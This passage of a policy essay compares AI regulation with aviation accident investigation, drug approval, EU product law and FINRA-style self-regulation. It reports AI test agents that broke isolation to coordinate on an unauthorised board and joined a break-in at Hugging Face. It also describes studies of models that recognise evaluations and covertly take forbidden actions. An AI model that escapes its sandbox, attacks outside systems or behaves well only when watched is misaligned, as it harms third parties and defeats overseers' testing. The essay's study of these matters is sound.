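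Governments also have less reason to delegate assessment in AI than in aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This seems right if the government can pay enough to hire the experts. Otherwise, assigning private assessors at random is the best available substitute.

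Boeing had commercial reasons to present the MAX as a modest change to an aircraft that pilots already knew. AI developers could be tempted to use version numbers to present a new model as a similarly modest change. Anthropic's framework guards against this by requiring new documentation whenever a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards.

### Finding causes without assigning blame

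Accident investigators follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The annex says that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it may take part. Indonesia therefore led the Lion Air investigation, and American investigators represented the United States, where the aircraft was designed.

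The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. It can take charge of wreckage and recorders and subpoena documents and witnesses. It brings the manufacturer and the airline into the investigation for their expertise, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. The board can't change rules or fine anyone. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to an accident under investigation, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

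People tell investigators more when their answers are less likely to harm them. American courts may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which keeps the search for causes separate from the dispute over money. Victims can still sue and rely on the underlying facts, so a no-blame investigation does not shield a company from liability.

Annex 13 also covers serious incidents in which nobody was harmed, such as two aircraft nearly colliding. A confidential reporting system covers smaller mistakes. It grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill, but United had warned only its own pilots.

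Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report errors to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. If the error was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty. AI laws already protect whistleblowers, who accuse others, but an engineer at an AI company who had misconfigured a sandbox would be reporting their own mistake, as these pilots do, and would need a similar promise before doing so.

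### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53, which sets the 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, covers four kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

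Three of the four kinds therefore require that somebody has already been harmed. A similar rule in aviation would have excluded the United crew's near miss. Anthropic's framework would also cover thefts of weights that hurt nobody, but it still requires death or injury for loss of control. That requirement is misplaced, because a loss of control that hurts nobody is the sort of near miss from which developers could learn most.

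California also gives the public much less information than the NTSB does. The reports are exempt from public-records law, and the state is to publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not set up a team of engineers to find out what happened.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best test so far of how AI accidents are investigated. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and the evaluator METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research also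 published reports.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

The investigation had some advantages over an air crash investigation. The agents left a much richer written record than a cockpit voice recorder provides, and outside experts published their findings about six weeks after the attack, whereas a major NTSB investigation often takes a year or more. A developer can also run the same model in the same situation again, hundreds of times if necessary. However, investigators may never find a cause as specific as a cracked bolt, because they can show what the agents wrote and did but cannot fully explain why training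 produced agents that behaved this way.

The investigators' powers were much weaker than the NTSB's. OpenAI held the transcripts and the models, and METR and Redwood could examine only what it gave them. Neither could demand a document, question an unwilling employee or oblige OpenAI to answer a recommendation. It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident. Because nobody was hurt, the incident would have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and whether they did is open to dispute.

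Other bodies can compel evidence. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, and Senate committees can issue subpoenas. The Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating the leading AI companies, can demand documents. But these bodies look for wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers will review every answer. Nobody could both compel evidence and investigate without assigning blame, as the NTSB does.

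### An investigation board for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called in 2016 for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. He wanted independent experts to review major systems before use, monitor them and study their failures.

The American government has since tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought together officials and company experts to study major attacks. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to officials' email and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft cooperated with the review, but the board could not have forced it to. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. The department did not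 need Congress's consent because an executive order had created the board.

A board to investigate AI accidents would need a law giving it subpoena power and permanent staff. It should also be separate from any regulator. Sunstein's proposed AI commission would have powers to investigate, but it would sometimes have to examine its own rules and approvals. Congress removed that conflict of interest from aviation. The police would still handle deliberate attacks, as they do when somebody brings down an aircraft on purpose.

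The case for an AI accident investigation board is stronger than the case for an AI regulator modeled on the FAA, because investigators start from a failure that has already happened. Their findings can also help a regulator learn which tests it should have required.

### Certifying countries

ICAO sets minimum standards and audits whether each country supervises its own aviation properly, but it does not approve airliners. Much of the pressure to comply comes from other governments. The FAA, for example, won't let airlines add flights to the United States if their home country falls short of ICAO standards. Mexico's airlines were under this restriction from 2021 to 2023.

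Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed an AI version of aviation certification in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, not companies or models, according to whether they enforce agreed standards. Member countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would restrict those countries' access to inputs such as advanced chips. Governments would still regulate their own companies, and the organisation could check a couple of hundred regulators instead of thousands of firms.

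This pressure would be harder to apply in AI. Officials can stop a foreign airline's planes from landing, but people can use a foreign model over the internet or download it. The pressure in aviation also depends on large markets disciplining smaller countries that want access to them. In AI, most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and smaller countries want access to their models. A country such as Belgium seems unlikely to refuse every product made with American AI because the American regulator had failed an audit.

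In September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* gathered reactions. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, thought aviation's no-blame learning culture was particularly relevant and urged governments not to wait for a catastrophe. Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association argued that AI could make the same progress in much less time than aviation, which took most of the 20th century, because people already know what the result should look like. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law, was more doubtful. He said that nobody disputes the need for aircraft safety, but there is little agreement on how far to prioritise safety in AI, and the United States and China would have to lead.

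Tan identifies the real obstacle, but an agreement may not need to include everyone at the start. ICAO set standards for most of the world even though the Soviet Union did not join until 1970. However, a dangerous AI model built outside an agreement could harm people everywhere, whereas unsafe Soviet airliners mainly endangered the people on board.

### Learning from crashes

Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, to simulate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers everywhere applied the finding. Critics of the comparison with AI argue that AI developers won't have decades to learn this way, and that the worst AI accident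 might leave nobody able to investigate it.

Thousands of copies of a model can together gather years of experience in days, which weakens the objection about time. A developer can also correct every copy it runs simultaneously, whereas airlines have to modify aircraft one by one. Moreover, the aviation industry no longer depends on crashes to discover hazards. From the late 1990s, as fatal accidents became rare, American airlines and regulators increasingly searched the records of ordinary flights for signs of danger. By the FAA's count, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent in a decade.

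But learning quickly from an accident is useful only if someone acts on what was learned. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The agency had decades of experience, knew about the fault and had clear power to ground the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The Ethiopian crash followed three months later.

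The comparison with aviation fails for irreversible harm. Governments grounded every MAX within days of the Ethiopian crash, and the aircraft stayed grounded for about 20 months. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't withdraw one whose weights it has published or one that has copied itself somewhere the developer can't reach.

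## Approval of medicines and product safety law

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to prove to a government agency that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. In the United States, that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar body for software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI models needed an FDA-like review before wide release. For its AI rules, the European Union borrowed instead from its law on lifts, toys and machinery, which lets many manufacturers certify their own products.

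### How a medicine reaches patients

A drug passes through the following stages, with the FDA's typical numbers of participants.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | What the maker needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | No people | Whether it is too toxic to try on people |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | What dose is safe |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, and its common side effects |
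| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it works better than a dummy pill or an existing treatment |
| After approval | Anyone whose doctor prescribes it | Its rare and slow side effects |

A drug's maker runs and pays for the trials, and FDA staff reanalyse the data. Any approval is for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. The maker bears the burden of proof, so if the results are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. Such a rule would matter even more for AI, because tests of frontier models often end without a clear answer.

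Even large trials miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 10,000 cases among ten million users. Makers therefore have to keep reporting side effects after approval, and the FDA can demand more studies, restrict the drug or withdraw it. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004. That year its maker, Merck, stopped selling it after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

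### Laws that came after deaths

The FDA acquired these powers in stages. Under a 1906 law it could act against mislabelled medicines, but only once they were on sale. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a sweet-tasting industrial solvent. The company tested the mixture's flavour but not whether the solvent was poisonous, and the mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

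The 1938 law largely kept American pharmacies from selling thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking the company seeking approval for better evidence until German doctors discovered the harm in 1961. The company had meanwhile given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in loosely supervised "trials". In 1962 Congress required makers to prove that a drug works, replaced automatic approval after 60 days with a requirement that the FDA approve each new drug, and put human trials under the agency's supervision.

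Disasters have helped pass drug laws that were already drafted. Reformers had drafted a stronger drug law in 1933, and that year the FDA displayed harmful products to win support, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Congress still did not act for five years. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on drug legislation since 1959, at first mainly because of high prices, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported the thalidomide story. Legislators in a hurry then used the bill they had, which is why a scandal over safety produced a law requiring proof that drugs work. People who want a good AI law after a disaster therefore need to draft it beforehand.

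The cause of these deaths and injuries was also unusually easy to see. The victims of the elixir had all drunk the same medicine, and thalidomide caused deformities that doctors rarely saw otherwise. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common anyway, and researchers took years to establish the connection. Much of the harm from AI may be similarly hard to trace. If a model helps criminals commit 10 per cent more fraud, nobody can tell which victims would otherwise have kept their money.

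The EU is the main exception to the pattern, since no disaster prompted it to propose its AI Act in 2021. Governments can therefore legislate before a disaster, although the EU has since postponed much of the Act.

### The conditions for an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA, study "approval regulation", in which a government requires a minimum level of experimentation and grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results. They found four ways in which this approach would fit frontier AI badly if governments simply copied it.

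A regulator must define a product before approving it. A drug application specifies a molecule, a dose and a use. With AI, the product might be the model's weights, the chatbot built on them, or an agent that combines the weights with a web browser and a company's passwords. A regulator that approved only the weights would know little about the agent.

The regulator must also know roughly which harms to look for. Trial designers decide in advance what to measure, such as deaths within a year. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can specify the probability, or even the form, of the dangers AI poses. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from a gamble with known odds. AI regulators can partly meet the requirement to know what to look for. Testers can measure whether a model finds flaws in software, but they have no agreed measure of whether it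 would resist being switched off.

Approval also works best when most of the harm stays with the user, so that stopping sales stops the harm. Harm from AI can spread to people who never used the model. Antibiotics pose a similar problem because they breed resistant bacteria that infect other patients, and approving each antibiotic separately has done little to solve it.

One company usually applies for a drug's approval and is responsible for the drug afterwards. With AI, one company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may connect it to a hospital's records, and each can blame the others for a failure.

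AI meets some of the conditions that make approval attractive. Few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could find them, and buyers can't easily judge a model's safety. Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued in 2010 that approval may even enlarge a market, because people buy more readily when they trust that someone has excluded the bad products. A hospital that now hesitates to give an AI agent access to its records might buy one that had passed a credible review.

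Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from other forms of AI regulation and improve testing methods, which could remove some of these obstacles. Drug law also changed as testing improved. British researchers published the first modern randomised trial, of the antibiotic streptomycin, in 1948, and Congress required well-controlled trials in 1962. But Congress had already required some testing in 1938, before these methods were established. The 1938 law, with its 60-day limit and its power to object, may be a better model for AI now than today's drug approval process.

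### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a useful one. Unless its tests improve, it can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

Suppose that 5 out of every 100 new AI models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A regulator that stops every flagged model will stop four dangerous models, release one, and needlessly delay nine or ten harmless ones. If the regulator lowers the threshold for flagging a model, the test might flag 95 per cent of the dangerous models but also 40 per cent of the harmless ones. The regulator would then release only 0.25 dangerous models on average, but delay 38 harmless ones. This stricter rule prevents 0.75 dangerous releases and causes 28.5 extra delays, so it is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 38 times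 as much harm as a delay. A release probably does that much harm if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but this is doubtful if the model only makes spam slightly more effective.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 what risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the total harm to patients. The usual limit in trials is 2.5 per cent. The three put the best limit at about 25 per cent for pancreatic cancer, because it kills most patients and had no effective treatment, and at just over 1 per cent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. Like a single limit for all drugs, a single standard for all AI uses would be wrong. Defenders who need a model to repair hospital software could reasonably get it before the public does, much as the FDA lets some dying patients take unapproved drugs.

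The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Critics answered that the decline had started earlier and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. However large the loss was, officials had little reason to notice it. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide out, but officials received no such recognition for approving a useful drug six months sooner. This changed somewhat in the 1980s, when people with AIDS protested against delays and the FDA began to speed up its reviews.

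Political pressure may push an AI regulator towards too little caution, although people often infer from the regulation of medicines that it would be too cautious. Delay is expensive for a few very rich companies whose leaders have direct access to the president, while the people whom a dangerous model would harm don't yet know that they would be affected.

### A product that can change and notice the test

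A tablet sold today contains the same molecule as the one tested in the trial, but an AI model can change after approval. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could strip the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A company can also give an unchanged model new abilities by connecting it to new tools.

The FDA has partly solved this for medical devices that contain AI. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a manufacturer can describe its planned changes and how it will test them, and the agency can approve the plan with the device. Changes outside the plan may need a new review. This could work for a developer that updates a model on its own computers, but it can't control changes made by strangers who have downloaded the weights.

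American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, which narrows the difference between a drug's stated use and a model's open-ended one. In a 2006 study, David Radley and colleagues found that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses. But a doctor still has to prescribe the drug, and the patient can't change what it does by asking, whereas a model's users can do something close to that.

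The most serious failure of the comparison is that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Patients in a drug trial may also react to knowing that they are taking part, so researchers hide from them who receives the drug, but the drug itself cannot detect the trial.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as the likelier test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

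A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to deceive its users. The training cut the rate at which the model secretly took forbidden actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. It misbehaved more when the researchers removed such remarks from its written reasoning, and less when they added them. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising tests, although the experiment could not show how much would survive in ordinary use.

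In February 2026, Apollo did a preliminary examination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model's output described the situation as a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. In drug approval, a report like this would not count as a trial result.

Product regulators have already dealt with products that recognise tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the laboratory emissions test and to run cleanly only then. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the permitted level. The EU has since added road tests to its approval of new cars. AI developers can likewise build tests from records of real use or watch models closely after release. Unlike Volkswagen's software, however,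 a model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. A fully realistic test of a hacking agent would also be more dangerous than a road test, because the agent would have real systems to attack.

Researchers can also weaken the internal patterns that a model uses to represent being in a test. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved worse in some experiments. Testers can use this method to correct their results if they have found the right patterns. Evaluation awareness is less damaging to tests of ability, because developers can train a copy of the model to do its best at a dangerous task. Tests of what a model can do are therefore a more reliable basis for approval than tests of how it tends to behave.

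### "Just like an FDA drug"

Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, compared AI models to medicines on 6 May 2026, while the White House was deciding how to respond to Anthropic's model Mythos. He said officials were studying an order to keep risky models from the public until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

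His colleagues objected within hours. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the real problem was that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities in about six months, so the country needed to strengthen its own systems. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that by 13 May Hassett had told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

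The draft order was much weaker than the comparison suggested. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that developers would have chosen whether to give the government access to a model for 90 days before launch, and that a clause ruled out compulsory licensing. President Trump nevertheless cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". He had just spoken to Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* adds that Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were surprised and unhappy.

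Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. After that, it releases the model first to "trusted partners" chosen with the government, which might include hospitals and banks. A developer that declines faces no penalty, but may find it harder to win government contracts.

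The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no compulsory licence or clearance. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks thought the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release. In a post reproduced in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative media site NewsBusters, he also noted that the order forbade the licensing that might have turned it into an "FDA for AI". In July Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, went further and told the *Financial Times*, "There will not be an FDA for AI," as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

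Hassett was comparing drug approval with a plan that was still being prepared. By the time the order was issued, officials mentioned the FDA mainly to deny any resemblance. The text of the order supports them, because it does not require the developer to prove anything or the government to make a decision at the end of the 30 days, whereas even the 1938 drug law let officials object.

Görgen also notes a difference in who does the testing. The FDA is a civilian agency whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. The NSA works in secret to protect national security, so it may learn what a model can do without telling the people who will use it. However, some tests of hacking or weapons need secrecy, because published results could guide attackers.

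In practice the government has gone further than the order, as its June restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that the companies went along because resisting would have been worse for them than complying. *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) describes a government that opposes regulation but intervenes case by case without clear rules. The administration has since finalised its voluntary framework, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News). It had still not published the document in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director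 would not say which companies were taking part.

Even opponents of drug-style approval dislike this arrangement. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed for a fast-moving technology, but it also says the present system seems arbitrary because companies have no public standard for what makes a model dangerous. De Mooy proposes that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep the tests themselves secret, as export controls on encryption long did. Developers would then know beforehand what they have to show, which is the most useful feature of drug approval, and the government would not need to create a new agency.

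In September the White House moved further from an approval system with an accord that six companies signed voluntarily. Trump called this approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The AI Act as product law

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, extends a system that European countries have used for decades to let goods cross their borders. Under that system, the law sets broad safety requirements, for example that a machine must not trap its user's hand, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer checks its product, signs a declaration that it complies and attaches the letters "CE". It can then sell the product throughout the EU. For more dangerous products, an independent organisation called a notified body must also check the evidence.

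The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use.

| Class | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people by their social behaviour | Forbidden |
| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants, or AI in a medical device | Conformity assessment and CE marking before sale |
| Limited risk | A chatbot that answers customers | Users must learn that they are dealing with AI |
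| Minimal risk | A spam filter | No new duties |

For a high-risk system, the conformity assessment covers how the provider manages risks, chooses its data, keeps records, and ensures accuracy, security and human oversight. The provider of a hiring tool may do the assessment itself, while AI in a medical device usually goes to the notified body that already checks such devices. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the original one. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents, and national authorities can order the system off the market.

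Product safety law, like medicines law, puts the burden of proof on the maker, but the maker often judges its own evidence. This is cheaper and faster than agency approval. It works for a toaster because engineers know how toasters fail and the standards set out what to test. Nobody has comparable experience of hiring software that treats some applicants unfairly, and this kind of harm is hard to fit into product law. Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* notes that product rules can miss effects on fundamental rights that don't look like harm to a consumer.

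Sorting by use also fails for a model with no fixed use. The European Commission's original proposal had no rules for such models. Legislators added a chapter on them during negotiations, with more urgency after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by simulated attacks), reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These models carry no CE mark, and developers don't need permission to release them.

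The EU has put the Act into effect in steps. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

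The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI within regulated products. One reason was that the standards bodies had not finished their work, so companies would have had to comply without knowing the details. Standards writers normally record what an industry has learned, but here they had to write before the industry had that knowledge. So the rules for the most powerful models, which critics expected to fit product law worst, are in force before the ordinary product rules.

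### Dangers before the sale

Many critics object that product law doesn't apply until a company sells something, so it misses earlier dangers. A company might lose control of a model during training, a spy might steal the weights before release, or staff might use an unreleased model to automate the company's research. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a developer's own tests, with no customer involved.

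The AI Act gives this objection some support. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

But the duties in the chapter on general-purpose models begin earlier than a toy maker's. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. The accompanying code of practice commits signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to assessing risks throughout that lifecycle, with lighter tests at points fixed in advance. Meta refused to sign, and xAI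 signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The objection therefore holds for models that a company never intends to sell, but is weaker for models being prepared for sale. The gap could grow if a developer finds its best model more valuable for research than for sale. It could keep the model in-house for a year and argue that this research is not essential to any product it sells. The Commission might disagree, but the dispute would begin after the model was already in use.

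Drug law is stricter on this point than European product law, but it once had the same weakness. Thalidomide reached 20,000 Americans without ever being approved for sale, because the law concentrated on the market and left trials largely to the company. Since the 1962 reform, a company has needed the FDA's agreement before the first volunteer takes a drug, and by default it gets an answer within 30 days. The equivalent for AI would be a permit for internal use, as the rules for aircraft prototypes also suggest. The case for such a permit is, if anything, stronger than in medicine, because nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, whereas people who join a drug trial accept the risk.

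## Financial self-regulation and audit

Some people in Washington who opposed an FDA for AI were more receptive to a comparison with Wall Street. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and the government supervises, regulates American stockbrokers. In the summer of 2026, FINRA became the leading model for an American regulator of frontier AI. The agreement that the White House and six companies signed in September dropped most of that model and more closely resembles the way large companies check their own accounts.

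### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government supervisor, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Nearly every firm that trades shares for the American public has to join, and there are more than 3,000 such firms. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 from the industry.

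If FINRA wants to stop brokers from selling a risky product to pensioners, its staff draft a rule and its board approves it. The rule takes effect only if the SEC agrees, and the SEC can also rewrite it. FINRA's examiners then inspect firms' records. A broker who breaks the rule may have to pay a fine or leave the profession. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

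Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas thinks they suit industries that change too fast for a government agency to follow. A private body can also pay its staff more. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress would let an agency pay a civil servant.

### From Thomas's proposal to the Bessent plan

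In April 2026 Thomas proposed a federally supervised body like FINRA for AI. His detailed version of 30 July keeps all of FINRA's main features: compulsory membership, industry funding, binding rules, an independent majority on the board and a government supervisor. The body would cover any developer with a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The supervisor would control this threshold, because companies could otherwise set it to suit themselves.

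Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June, but only Google adopted FINRA's structure, under the name "FARO". Anthropic's framework, like Amodei's proposal for an agency modelled on the FAA, had binding rules and a government supervisor but did not put the industry in charge of writing them. OpenAI wanted to build on the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

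The government was meanwhile improvising. It froze Anthropic's models, including Fable 5, with an export-control order in June and put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both actions had the government authority that backs FINRA, but lacked FINRA's written rules and appeals procedure. Officials had lifted both restrictions by the end of July.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay setting out his proposal for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Developers would give the body their models up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. The industry would fund the body, and the American government would supervise it. Independent members would hold most of the board's seats, and Axios reports that Hassabis wanted winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, among them. The funding, board and supervision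 follow FINRA's, but participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Self-regulation by brokers was also voluntary at first under a 1938 law, and Congress did not require most firms to join FINRA's forerunner until 1983. But staying out was expensive, because members could offer one another discounts that they refused to outsiders. Hassabis expects AI companies to value the prestige of having a model that merits testing. That is a weaker incentive than the discounts, particularly for a company with doubts about its next model. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the government could limit its AI purchases to developers that meet the body's standards.

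Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for a similar regulator. Like FINRA, it would be independent and report to the SEC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* noted that nobody had settled how the body would raise its money, or whether it would have a right to examine models or need each developer's permission.

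Hassabis's idea won some unexpected support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had helped defeat the May order and celebrated that its replacement didn't include licensing, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Yet the final stage of Hassabis's plan would require approval before release, since a model that failed the tests could not enter the American market. The comparison with FINRA seems to have made pre-release approval acceptable to people who disliked it when it was compared with the FDA. The comparison can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hassabis's plan also differs in substance by having a private body make the decisions.

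The support did not last long enough to produce a regulator. By August a draft order to create one had reportedly stalled.

### The White House Accord

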